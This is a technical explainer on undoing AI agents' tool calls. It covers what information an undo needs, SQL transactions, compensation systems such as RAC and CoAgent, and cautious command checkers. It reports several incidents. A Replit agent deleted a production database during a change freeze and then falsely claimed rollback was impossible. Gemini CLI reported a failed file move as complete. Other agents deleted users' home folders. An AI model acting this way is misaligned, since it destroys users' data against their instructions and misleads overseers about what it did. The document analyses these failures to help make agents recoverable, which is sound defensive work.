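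PostgreSQL also has a command that inserts a row, or updates the existing one if the new row would conflict with it. As with Kim's `put`, the response shows which of the two happened. PostgreSQL returns the values from before the update if the row already existed, and normally returns nulls for the old values if the row is new. To tell these cases apart, the agent should test a column that can never be null, such as the row's identifier, because an existing row may have had nulls in its other columns.

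An agent could instead read the old value before it makes the change. But someone else might change the data between the read and the write, and the agent would then restore an outdated value. A database that returns the old value as part of the write avoids this problem.

The `GET` option of Redis's `SET` command returns a key's old value, which an agent can use to undo the change, but only if the response arrives. Suppose a key holds "red", and an agent sets it to "blue" with this option. Redis makes the change, but the reply containing "red" is lost. When the agent repeats the command, Redis returns "blue" as the old value. If the agent uses that value to undo the change, the key stays "blue".

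The same thing happens with a set. The first `add` inserts Ada, but the response gets lost. The retry returns false because she is already a member, and the agent concludes that it has nothing to undo. In both cases the retry left the data unchanged, as an idempotent call should, but only the first response contained the information needed for the undo. An idempotency key helps only if the server saves its original response and sends it again.

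### Finding the inverse's inputs automatically

An agent that makes dozens of calls has to match each undo with the right identifiers and old values. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this outside the agent's reasoning. In the paper's example, an agent booking a trip books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so it has to cancel the first two bookings.

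RAC intercepts every tool call. It logs the tool's name and arguments before the call runs and adds the response afterwards. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, and otherwise asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it rolls back all the completed calls in reverse order, so that it cancels each call only after cancelling any that depended on it.

To reverse a call, RAC first needs the name of the tool that reverses it. For `book_flight`, this is `cancel_flight`. Perera and colleagues call such a match a compensation pair. The term fits because cancelling may not fully undo the booking, since the airline may keep a fee or sell the seat to someone else in the meantime.

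RAC then has to fill in the second tool's arguments. For example, `book_flight` takes a flight number, a seat class and a passenger identifier, but `cancel_flight` needs the confirmation reference that the airline returned, which RAC extracts from the logged response. Refunds that need the identifier of the original charge can require the same step.

A developer can specify which tool undoes which, and where each argument comes from, when setting up the agent. Perera and colleagues also propose letting a tool's maker declare the pair once for everyone. They would extend the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and use tools, with an annotation called `x-compensation-tool`. For `book_flight`, the value would be "cancel_flight". MCP already has standard hints about a tool's effects, and this annotation would add the name of the tool that reverses them.

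The annotation does not specify which part of the response to pass to `cancel_flight`. If the developer hasn't specified it either, RAC asks a language model to infer it from the logged inputs and outputs. The model also chooses the reversing tool if nobody has declared one. This reintroduces some of the guesswork that the log was meant to avoid. A booking response might contain a booking number, a payment number and a confirmation reference, only one of which would work with `cancel_flight`.

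A timed-out booking is even harder to undo because RAC's log has the arguments but no response from which to extract a confirmation reference. If RAC treats the timeout as temporary and retries without an idempotency key, it may book a second seat and later cancel only the second booking.

#### How well it worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with two versions of an ordinary agent, one with extra instructions about recovering from errors, and with SagaLLM, an earlier system by Chang and Geng. SagaLLM plans the whole task in advance and uses a language model to choose the compensating calls and their inputs. Perera and colleagues could not run its published code without errors, so they repaired it. They ran each task three times.

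On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs across types of business. SagaLLM did about equally well, while the ordinary agent succeeded in 45% to 90%. But the benchmark can count handing a customer to a human as a success. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% but fully completed only 2% of runs, compared with 99% for RAC.

These scores measure whether an agent copes with failures in general. Perera and colleagues added a task that tested undoing most directly. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while both ordinary agents failed every time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

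RAC succeeded in two of six attempts to cancel two flights. In these runs, the language model chose the reversing tool and its inputs. Perera and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 did worse because it made things up. They report no runs of this task in which a developer supplied the tool pairs and inputs, which would have shown whether the model's choices were the problem.

The results on other tasks are also hard to interpret with so few runs. For one scheduling task, one table in the paper shows RAC succeeding in all three runs, while another shows it succeeding in only one of three. The experiments suggest that planning everything in advance can waste a lot of computation. In an extra test of one task without limits, SagaLLM kept replanning, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) before it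 gave up.

#### When no compensating tool exists

If RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues give the example of a `print` command, which has no "unprint". If RAC reported an error every time a compensating tool was missing, it would disrupt a lot of normal work.

`send_email` usually has no "unsend" operation. If an agent emails a customer about a booking and a later step fails, RAC skips the email during the rollback, just as it skips a harmless lookup. The customer still has a message about a booking that no longer exists, and the rollback doesn't alert the agent or the user. RAC also skips calls to tools that permanently delete files.

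Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and suggest that future versions could let the user decide, or ask a language model whether the tool has side effects. Lyu and colleagues are more cautious and mark irreversible tools in advance. Their system delays calls to these tools until no earlier agent's work could require undoing them.

In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops if one compensating call fails, and the user gets an error report. For example, if an airline refuses to cancel a flight, any bookings the agent made before that flight stay in place.

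### Recreating a deleted object

An agent trying to undo a deletion may have a complete copy of the deleted object and permission to create a new one, but the service gives the new object a new identifier. Anything that refers to the old identifier no longer works.

AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that controls who can use what in an AWS account, gives each user and role a unique ID in addition to its name. A role is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. Suppose the access policy of a storage folder lets a role called `report-writer` read the files. When someone saves this policy, AWS stores the role's unique ID in place of its name. If an agent deletes the role and creates another with the same name and permissions, the new role has a different ID, so the policy does not give it access. Someone has to edit the policy and enter the role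 again.

This is a deliberate security measure. Without it, anyone who could delete and create roles could take over the access that other people had granted to an old role. But it means that the agent can't fully restore a role by recreating it. The agent also has to find and repair every policy that referred to the old role, and some of those policies may be in accounts it can't see.

Programs often use a secret access key to log in as an IAM user. If the user is deleted and recreated, every program that used the old key also needs a new one, because AWS offers no way to attach an old key to a new user. AWS shows a key's secret only once, when it creates the key.

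Kubernetes lets a new object reuse a deleted object's name but not its UID. An agent that deletes an object and recreates it from the same configuration file gets an object with the same name and a new UID, which can cut a program off from its data. A Kubernetes program reserves storage through an object called a claim, and an administrator can configure the storage to survive when someone deletes the claim. The storage then keeps a reference to the old claim's UID, so Kubernetes does not reconnect it to a new claim with the same name. The data are still there, but an administrator has to remove the old reference before the new claim can use the storage.

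New identifiers also make it harder to undo several calls in a row. Suppose an agent creates a project, which the service numbers 17, and later deletes it by mistake. To undo both calls, its software first reverses the deletion by recreating the project, which now gets the number 23. It then tries to reverse the original creation by deleting project 17, the number in its log. That project no longer exists, so the call fails and project 23 remains. To prevent this, the software has to record that 17 has become 23 and replace the number in all the remaining undo calls.

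If the client can choose the identifier, an agent can restore a deleted record under its old one. DynamoDB allows this for an item's key. PostgreSQL accepts an explicit number for a `serial` column, so an agent that deleted a user with `RETURNING *` can insert the row again with its old number. References to that number then work again, unless the deletion also removed the rows that contained them. `RETURNING` covers only the table named in the command, so the response would not include rows that the database deleted from other tables.

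## Overwrites, hard deletes and truncation

A database that returns the old value along with a write is unusual. When an agent writes a file, it normally gets back a short confirmation, and `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files, prints nothing if it succeeds. The arguments of these calls don't contain the old data either:

- A call that writes a file contains the file's path and its new content.
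- A call that deletes a file contains only the path.
- A call that truncates a file, cutting it to a given length, contains the path and a number.

### How much information an overwrite destroys

Suppose `notes.txt` holds 1,000 bytes and an agent replaces its content with the word "done". The old file was 8,000 bits long, so it could have been any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files, and the overwrite would have turned each of them into the same four bytes.

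To restore the right file, the agent needs extra information that identifies it. A message of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ files, so covering all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-byte files takes at least 8,000 bits. In the worst case, then, the agent needs as much information as the old file contained, whatever the encoding. If the old length is unknown and could be anything up to 1,000 bytes, the number of possibilities grows by only about 0.4%, and 8,001 bits are enough.

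The agent often needs less than this. English text compresses well because most sequences of letters never occur in it. If a program generated the file from data that still exist, the agent can run the program again. But in both cases the agent is relying on knowledge from outside the call.

The same count shows how much information a response must contain to make an operation reversible. Adding a member to a set destroys at most one bit, which a true-or-false response can hold, but replacing a map entry can destroy the whole old entry. A checksum is too short to restore lost contents. If a service returned a 256-bit checksum of the old `notes.txt`, an average of 2⁷⁷⁴⁴ possible files of that length would share it. The agent could use the checksum to confirm that a copy matches the old file, but it would first have to find one.

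Truncating a 1,000-byte file to 200 bytes destroys the last 800 bytes, which could have held any of 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ values. On Linux, truncating a file to more than its current length extends it with zero bytes. This destroys only the old length, which the agent needs to cut the file back. If the file already ended in zeros, the agent can't tell which zeros are new.

### Idempotent calls

An agent can't undo an idempotent call using only the call's arguments if the call can change something and the service accepts a repeat. Repeating the call leaves the state unchanged, so the same final state can follow from different starting states. For example, after an agent writes "done" to `notes.txt`, it can't tell from the call and the result whether the file already contained "done".

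The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines PUT and DELETE, which store and remove a document, as idempotent. The agent can't undo either request from its arguments if the address could have held anything beforehand. This definition covers only the effect the client asked for, so a server may still keep old versions, and some do.

Under RFC 9110, a server that creates a document in response to a PUT must reply with the code 201, "Created". The agent can then undo the request with a DELETE. If the server replaced an existing document, it replies with a different success code, so the agent learns that it overwrote something but not what. Similarly, many servers return an error when a client deletes a document that doesn't exist. On those servers, a successful DELETE shows that there was a document, but not what it contained.

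Lyu and colleagues treat idempotence as the sign of a blind write, but they mention an exception, a partial update that merges new fields into an existing record. Repeating this update has no further effect, yet they class it as a read-modify-write because the result depends on the old record. Like an overwrite, it can't be undone from its arguments. If an agent merges "city: Oslo" into a customer's record, the arguments don't contain the previous city.

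### What a precondition has to establish

The argument from idempotence does not apply when a precondition makes the service reject a repeated call. Plain `rm`, for example, returns an error when the file is already gone.

An agent can undo an overwrite or a delete from the call's arguments only if the operation's precondition leaves one possible old value. The precondition of `rm` establishes only that a file existed, and a file of 1,000 bytes could have had any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different contents, so `rm` can't be undone this way.

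The Unix command `rmdir` has such a precondition, because it removes only empty directories. An agent can therefore undo it by creating an empty directory with `mkdir`, though details such as the owner and permissions may differ. The command `rm -r` removes a directory and its contents, and `mkdir` can't restore the contents.

Plain `mkdir` fails if the name is taken, so an agent can undo a successful call with `rmdir`. With the option `-p`, `mkdir` also succeeds when the directory already exists, so running `rmdir` afterward might remove an empty directory that someone else created.

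In SQL, an agent can put the old value into the condition that selects the row:

`UPDATE products SET price = 500 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 400`

The old price was 400 if the database returns a count of one updated row, and the command changed nothing if the count is zero. The agent can make a deletion reversible in the same way by including every column's value in the condition.

This works only if the condition also identifies the row. Suppose an agent runs `UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'`. The command contains the old value, "open", but the agent can't use the status to tell the orders it just closed from those that were already closed.

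### Files

| Call | What its arguments contain | What else an exact undo needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file | Path and new content | The old content, or the fact that there was no file |
| Delete a file with `rm` | Path | The content and permissions |
| Move A onto an existing B | Both names | B's old content |
| Truncate a file | Path and length | Everything beyond that length |
| SQL `UPDATE` to a constant | New value and a condition | The old value in each affected row |
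| SQL `DELETE` | A condition | The complete rows |
| SQL `TRUNCATE` | The table's name | All the table's rows |
| SQL `DROP TABLE` | The table's name | The rows, column definitions, indexes and permissions |

Agents that work in a shell often write files with the operator `>`, which sends a command's output into a file. The shell empties the file before it runs the command. If an agent tries to sort a list with `sort names.txt > names.txt`, `sort` reads an empty file and writes nothing. The old content is also lost if the command fails, so an agent can't assume that a failed command left the file unchanged.

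The `>>` operator adds output to the end of a file. An agent that appends 20 bytes can undo this by removing the last 20 bytes, without knowing the file's old content or length. The undo is ambiguous only when it leaves an empty file. Because `>>` creates the file if it doesn't exist, the agent can't tell whether the file was already there and empty, or whether it should now be deleted.

`rm` removes a file's name and lets the system reuse the space at any time. Recovery software can sometimes find the bytes before the system overwrites them, but the file system has no call that restores the file, so `rm` counts as a hard delete.

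Whether a delete is hard depends on the service, and an agent can be wrong about it. In *Remediation*, a blog post about recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly recounts a case the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes, then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

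### SQL commands and transactions

`DELETE` without a condition and `TRUNCATE` both empty a table but keep its structure, while `DROP TABLE` removes the structure as well. In PostgreSQL, `DELETE` is the safer way to empty a table because an agent can ask for the deleted rows in the response, an option that `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE` lack.

A database can still reverse changes to its rows until the transaction that made them ends. A transaction is a group of commands that take effect together. The client starts the transaction and ends it with either `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which cancels them.

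`ROLLBACK` doesn't take the old values as arguments, but it still needs them, so the database keeps them until the transaction ends. MySQL normally stores them in an undo log, and PostgreSQL leaves the old versions of the rows in the table. Once the client commits, the database can discard the old values, and `ROLLBACK` can no longer undo those changes.

Whether `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE` can be rolled back depends on the database system. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can roll back both. In MySQL and Oracle, both commands commit immediately, even in the middle of a transaction. Oracle usually keeps a dropped table in a recycle bin, but not the rows of a truncated table.

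These immediate commits also make earlier commands in the same transaction permanent. Suppose an agent begins a transaction in MySQL, deletes 50 customers as a trial, and then truncates a table of old log entries. The truncation commits the whole transaction, including the deletion of the customers. If the agent then sends `ROLLBACK`, MySQL reports no error but does not restore the customers.

PostgreSQL does not allow `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction, so a rollback cannot undo it. To make the command reversible, an agent has to save the database's contents beforehand.

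An agent may also think it has a transaction when it doesn't. PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQL Server commit each command on its own unless the client has begun a transaction, and a transaction belongs to one connection. Some SQL tools open a new connection for every call. With such a tool, an agent might send `BEGIN`, `DELETE` and `ROLLBACK` as three separate calls:

1. The tool opens a connection, begins a transaction and closes the connection, which ends the transaction.
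2. The tool opens a second connection and runs the deletion, which the database commits at once.
3. The tool opens a third connection and sends `ROLLBACK`. PostgreSQL replies with a warning that no transaction is in progress.

The agent can avoid this by sending all its commands in one call, if the tool allows it. But it then has to decide between `COMMIT` and `ROLLBACK` before it has seen the results.

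Keeping one transaction open until the agent finishes its task would solve that, but it would hold up everyone else, because databases lock the rows that a transaction changes and an agent may spend minutes generating text between commands. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks designed to conflict. Two agents worked at the same time, each keeping its locks until it finished. They deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run, which forced one of them to start over, and they finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have working one after the other.

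### The Gemini CLI case

Gemini CLI is a command-line coding agent from Google. In July 2025 it reportedly lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, who described himself as a product manager trying out AI coding, not a developer, according to Slashdot. Gupta wrote about it in a post called "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files". Vanlightly notes that the post is no longer online, but the Hacker News discussion of it, copied on frontpage, quotes many of its main passages.

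Together they give this sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and tried a different approach.
3. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder one level up. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files into the folder, which didn't exist. It then moved the remaining subfolders separately.
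5. It listed the original folder, saw no files, and reported that this part of the job was complete.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the operation. The agent searched for the files without success and finally called the loss an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

According to Gupta, the Windows `move` command treats a missing destination as a new file name. The command would have renamed the first file "anuraag_xyz project" and then overwritten it with each later file in turn, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this account with the word "allegedly".

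There are good reasons to doubt Gupta's theory. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to analyse what went wrong. One commenter on Hacker News objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name and stops with an error. Another said that Windows creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that, on Gupta's theory, the last file should have turned up on his desktop under the folder's name, but the agent's listing showed nothing there. The same commenter suspected that the agent's restriction to its project folder was involved.

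Windows may also prompt for confirmation before it overwrites a file. Microsoft's *Move* lists one option to turn this prompt off and another to require it. A commenter said that the prompt appears by default unless the command runs from a batch file (a file containing a list of commands), which may be how the agent ran it. The theory could still be right despite this objection, but the first objection rules it out unless the agent moved the files one at a time.

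#### The same mistake elsewhere

A series of moves can overwrite one file after another, whatever happened to Gupta's files. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a clearer case. A Mac user asked the agent to rename several hundred images. The agent wrote a loop that built each new name with a feature of the bash shell, but the Mac was running zsh, which left that part of the name empty. The loop gave about 883 files the same name, so each move replaced the previous file, and only one image of about 50 kilobytes remained.

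Even if the agent's transcript contained all 883 original names, swapping the arguments of each move and working backwards would restore only the last image's name. The first reverse move would succeed, and the other 882 would fail because there would be no file left to move.

Moving a single file to a missing folder can go wrong on Windows in the way Gupta described. Johannes Sixt found that using Git to move `file` to `no-such-dir/` on Windows renamed the file to "no-such-dir" without an error. Sixt added a check that makes the command fail if the directory doesn't exist.

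PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, limits the damage by checking whether the destination file already exists. According to Microsoft, when its `Move-Item` command moves several files to a folder that doesn't exist, the first file takes the folder's name, and the command then reports that a file with that name already exists. The other files don't overwrite it, so an agent could undo the one mistaken move by renaming the file back.

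Linux's `mv` offers similar protection, but only partly by default. It fails if an agent passes it several files at once and the destination isn't a directory. It can't catch the mistake when a loop moves the files one at a time, because each command looks like an ordinary rename. The `-t` option makes `mv` treat the destination as a directory and fail if no such directory exists, and `-n` prevents it from replacing existing files. An agent that uses `-n` still has to check that each file moved, since `mv` may skip one without reporting it.

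Gemini CLI checked its work by looking in the original folder, but that folder would be empty whether the move succeeded or the files overwrote each other. Listing the destination would have revealed the problem, as would checking `mkdir`'s exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded.

By the time Gupta asked for an undo, the agent's picture of the files no longer matched the disk, and Vanlightly would not have trusted the agent even to attempt a repair. Vanlightly suggests that recovery in general may have to depend on systems outside the agent, such as backups or a journal that records each operation before it runs. For overwrites, the journal needs the old data as well as the commands, because the commands alone would let someone repeat what the agent did but not reverse it.

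### Saving the old data first

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, puts this outside the model's control. Whoever builds a tool has to supply its inverse along with it, and every tool with an inverse has three segments:

- `prepare` runs immediately before the change and saves whatever the inverse will need in a temporary directory, such as a copy of the database before `DROP DATABASE`.
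- `exec` makes the change, in this case by dropping the database.
- `reverse` is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state from the saved data. The system can run it at any time without consulting the model.

The same design would handle files that overwrite each other. Suppose an agent moves `a.txt` and then `b.txt` to `project`, believing `project` is a folder when no file or folder has that name.

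| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| `prepare` for the first move | Records that nothing is called `project` |
| `exec` | Renames `a.txt` to `project` |
| `prepare` for the second move | Finds a file called `project` and copies it |
| `exec` | Renames `b.txt` to `project`, replacing the first file |
| `reverse` for the second move | Renames `project` to `b.txt` and puts the copy back as `project` |
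| `reverse` for the first move | Renames `project` to `a.txt` |

The order of the last two steps matters. If the system started by reversing the first move, it would give the content of `b.txt` the name `a.txt`.

In this example, the `prepare` segment works without any information about what the agent was trying to do. It checks the disk, so it saves the right file even though the agent is wrong about the folder.

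#### Blind writes and writes that build on the old value

CoAgent needs these inverses mainly because several agents work on the same data at once. It sets the agents' order at the start, and the final result must be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. But their calls may arrive in a different order. When an agent's call arrives after a write by an agent later in the order, CoAgent handles it differently depending on whether that write was blind.

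Suppose the stock list shows 12 mugs. Agent A's call adds 5, and Agent B's call sets the number to 40. A's call is supposed to run first, but B's arrives first. In the intended order, the number would go from 12 to 17 and then to 40. When A's call arrives, the system records it but leaves the number at 40, because B's blind write would have erased A's change anyway.

Now suppose B wants to double the number. B's call arrives first and changes 12 to 24. Adding A's 5 would give 29, but the intended order gives 17 and then 34. The system therefore has to run the `reverse` segment of B's call to restore 12, then add 5, then double the result.

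A blind write is easy to reorder but hard to undo because it removes every trace of what came before. Doubling a whole number is harder to reorder but easier to undo, since the agent could halve the result, provided the number hasn't reached a limit. CoAgent still requires a `reverse` segment in both cases, though `prepare` may have little or nothing to save for some read-modify-writes.

#### Who writes the inverses

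Few existing tools come with `prepare` and `reverse` segments, so Lyu and colleagues have a separate agent, the ToolSmith, write them. The ToolSmith can read the target system but not change it. When a working agent needs to run a command that no tool covers, it sends the command to the ToolSmith, which works out what the command reads and changes, adds the two segments, and returns a finished tool.

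In a test on 71 troubleshooting tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, the ToolSmith started without any tools and ended up with 25. Of these, 12 changed the cluster, and the ToolSmith found an executable `reverse` for all 12. One of the 12 sets the number of running copies of a program, which is a small value to save. An inverse that runs may not restore every detail, and a cluster's settings are easier to save than a large database or a folder of images.

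The design also works only if every change to the shared data goes through one of these tools. A shop's live database doesn't meet this condition, because customers place orders while the agent works. If an order arrives after `prepare` copies the rows but before `exec` drops the database, the copy doesn't include it. To prevent this, the tool would have to block other writes before it starts copying.

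CoAgent keeps the saved copies in the agent's temporary directory, which it clears when the agent's session commits, on the assumption that nobody will need to undo anything after that. If the user discovers the next morning that the agent dropped the wrong database, `reverse` can't restore it because the copy is gone.

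## Commands whose arguments do not show what they will change

The command `rm notes.txt` destroys a file, but its arguments at least show which one. Many other commands specify their targets with a condition, a pattern or a variable, which the system resolves only when the command runs. Some commands also change things their text doesn't mention. To undo such a command, an agent needs a list of what the command changed as well as the old values.

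### Updates that select rows by a condition

Suppose a shop's `orders` table has five rows, and an agent closes every open order:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'`

To undo this, the agent swaps the two values and runs `UPDATE orders SET status = 'open' WHERE status = 'closed'`.

| Order | At the start | After the update | After the attempted undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | closed | open |
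| 2 | closed | closed | open |
| 3 | open | closed | open |
| 4 | closed | closed | open |
| 5 | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled |

The attempted undo also reopens orders 2 and 4, which were closed before the agent started. Any of the four closed orders could have been open before the update, so 2⁴ = 16 different tables lead to the same result. The database normally returns the number of rows it updated. Here that number is two, which leaves six possible tables, one for each way to choose two orders out of four. The count hardly helps in a large table. If ten of 1,000 closed orders are newly closed, there are more than 10²³ ways to choose them.

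The condition contains the old value, so the agent needs only the order numbers. In PostgreSQL, it can add `RETURNING id` to the update to get those numbers, 1 and 3, and then reopen those orders.

It can also look up the open orders first and put their numbers in the command:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE id IN (1, 3) AND status = 'open'`

The longer command does not change any order that arrived after the agent looked. If the database reports two updated rows, the agent can undo this call from its arguments. If it reports only one, someone else changed one of the two orders first, and the count doesn't show which.

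A condition can also depend on the date. The PostgreSQL documentation has an example that deletes every product whose `obsoletion_date` is "today". The same command deletes different products on different days, so a log without dates doesn't show which ones it deleted. The example ends with `RETURNING *`, so the response contains the deleted rows.

### Wildcards and variables in shell commands

When an agent runs `rm *.log`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files in the current folder before starting `rm`. The command text omits both the names and the folder. Once the files are gone, the agent can't use the pattern to recover the list, because it no longer matches anything. Last night's backup may contain the files, but it may also contain log files that a colleague deleted on purpose this morning. Running `echo *.log` beforehand prints the names of the files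 that `rm` would delete.

The arguments of `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*` don't show which folder the command will empty, because that depends on the value of the variable `BUILD`. If `BUILD` is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the computer that the agent has permission to delete. On Linux, `rm` refuses by default to delete the top-level folder `/`, but this check doesn't cover the folders inside it, which `/*` expands to. The shell option `set -u` prevents this mistake by stopping with an error when a variable is unset.

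Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which the coding agent Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last argument, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command targeted that entire folder as well as three ordinary ones.

The variable `HOME` normally refers to the user's home folder. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on several reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point `HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mainly when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which restricts the files its commands can reach. A command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"` looks the same whether or not the change to `HOME` took effect. An agent can easily make this mistake if its tool starts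 a new shell for each call, because a change made to a variable in one call is lost before the next.

Even a path written out in full can be misleading. According to *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a backslash just before a closing quotation mark made a recursive delete on Windows start at the root of the drive instead of the intended folder.

### Dependent rows, triggers and webhooks

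A foreign key is a column that refers to rows in another table. In IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option*, for example, a table of hard candies refers to a parent table of all candies. By default, the database will not delete a parent row while other rows refer to it. If the table's designer chose `ON DELETE CASCADE`, the database deletes the parent row and the rows that refer to it.

When an agent deletes candy 3 from the parent table, its command does not mention the second table, the cascade rule or the dependent rows that will also be deleted. The rule is in the database's schema, where someone may have put it years earlier. IBM says the main advantage of cascading deletes is that they need fewer SQL statements, but the extra statements would have left a record of what the agent deleted in its transcript.

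The response covers only the table in the command, so the agent has to read the dependent rows before a cascading deletion. To restore everything, it inserts the parent row first, since the database rejects a row that refers to a missing parent. Under `ON DELETE SET NULL`, the dependent rows survive but their references become null, and inserting the parent again doesn't reconnect them.

A trigger is a procedure that the database runs automatically when someone changes a table. For example, a trigger might reduce the stock of mugs whenever someone adds an order for one. Deleting the order doesn't put the mug back in stock unless another trigger does so. An undo can also set off triggers. If a trigger records every price change, restoring an old price adds a second entry to the price history.

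PostgreSQL's `RETURNING` clause shows the changed row as triggers modified it, but not what the triggers did to other tables. A rule on the table can also turn a `DELETE` into an `UPDATE`. The row then remains, perhaps marked as deleted, and an agent that tries to insert it again may get an error because its key is taken. The agent can detect the substitution by requesting the row's new values, which are normally null after a real deletion.

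A command can also change other systems through webhooks, which are requests that a service sends automatically to an outside address when something happens. Suppose an agent closes a support ticket, and a webhook tells the billing system to send the customer an invoice. The agent's call contains only the ticket number and the new status. If the agent reopens the ticket, the service may send a second webhook, but the billing system withdraws the invoice only if someone has programmed it to.

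It is hard to decide how far to trace such effects when judging whether a call can be undone. When a change incidentally notifies someone, Waghmare and Sufi rate it by whether the change itself can be undone. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every possible notification might rate the same call as less recoverable.

### Infrastructure tools that replace a resource

Terraform is a program that sets up servers, databases and other cloud resources from text files. A developer describes the desired setup in the files, and `terraform apply` makes the real resources match. The command contains no resource names.

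Some settings can't change while a resource exists, so Terraform deletes the resource and creates a new one. For example, AWS doesn't allow users to turn on encryption for an existing RDS database. If an agent changes `storage_encrypted = false` to `true` and applies the files, Terraform replaces the database with an empty one, unless a safeguard such as deletion protection stops it. The old rows survive only in a snapshot or another backup. Terraform requests a final snapshot by default, but a developer can turn this off.

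The agent can reverse the file edit by swapping `true` and `false`. If it then runs `terraform apply` again, Terraform replaces the database a second time, and the new database is unencrypted and empty.

The command `terraform plan` shows what Terraform would change before it changes anything. It lists each resource that Terraform would replace and marks the setting that forces the replacement. An agent can save the plan, check it, and then apply exactly those changes. Terraform rejects the saved plan if its record of the resources has changed since the plan was made.

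### Why a general-purpose tool has no single category

A tool that runs shell commands, SQL or code takes a whole program as its argument, so its name doesn't limit what a call can do in the way that a name like `add_stock` does. Through the same shell tool, an agent can list a folder with `ls`, create one with `mkdir build` or delete one with `rm -r build`. It can undo the `mkdir` from its arguments, but not the `rm`. If a developer has to choose one label for the tool, the only safe choice is "cannot be undone", and a person then has to approve every call, even `ls`.

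Checking a command's argument before running it helps, but the argument may not contain all the code that will run. For example, `./cleanup.sh` runs instructions stored in a file, which may change between the check and the run. Another command might download a program from the internet and run it immediately.

Even with the complete text, no checker can give the right answer every time. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way (Rice's theorem).

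Deleting a file is one such behaviour. Take any calculation *P* that doesn't touch any files, and write this script:

1. Run *P*.
2. Delete `notes.txt`.

Suppose a script runs a calculation, *P*, and then deletes a file. The script deletes the file only if *P* finishes, so a perfect checker for deletions could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all calculations, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same argument applies to overwriting a file, sending an email or any other action that an agent can't undo.

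Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. If an agent's tool stops every command after ten minutes, a checker could in principle run the command on a copy of the system and see what it changes. But the copy would have to include everything the command might read, such as the contents of the database, the time and the replies from other services, and these may differ when the real command runs.

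The theorem also leaves room for a checker that is right about many programs and admits when it doesn't know.

### What a cautious checker can do

A cautious checker treats every command as impossible to undo unless it matches one of a few narrow forms known to be safe. Its only mistakes are stopping commands that would have been harmless.

Waghmare and Sufi describe a registry that rates tools partly by their arguments. They argue that a rule that lowers a call's risk rating should describe a specific safe form, not merely check that no dangerous keyword appears. The registry gives any call it doesn't recognize the strictest of its five ratings. They warn that a statement starting with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, may still change data by calling a function that writes.

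| Form the checker could accept | Similar command to reject | Effect of the second command |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` with a plain path | `ls > notes.txt` | Replaces the content of `notes.txt` |
| `find` with a folder and a name pattern | `find . -name "*.log" -delete` | Deletes every match |
| `sort` with one file name | `sort -o names.txt names.txt` | Overwrites the file with the sorted version |
| `SELECT` with a list of columns from one ordinary table | `SELECT close_old_orders()` | Runs a function that may update any number of rows |

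In PostgreSQL, `SELECT * INTO old_orders FROM orders` creates a table, and `SELECT nextval('order_numbers')` advances a counter. A command can also contain a harmless query followed by a semicolon and a second statement that drops a table. A checker that accepts only a narrow form of query therefore has to match the entire text.

Tools with names that sound harmless need the same care. An AI model that helped Waghmare and Sufi review ratings recommended classing a tool called `browser_find` as read-only. It had overlooked an option that writes the tool's output to a file.

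Having the system enforce a limit is often easier than predicting what a command will do. If the agent logs in to the database with a read-only account, the database rejects attempted writes, however the statement is worded. Someone still has to check which functions that account may call, because a database function can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

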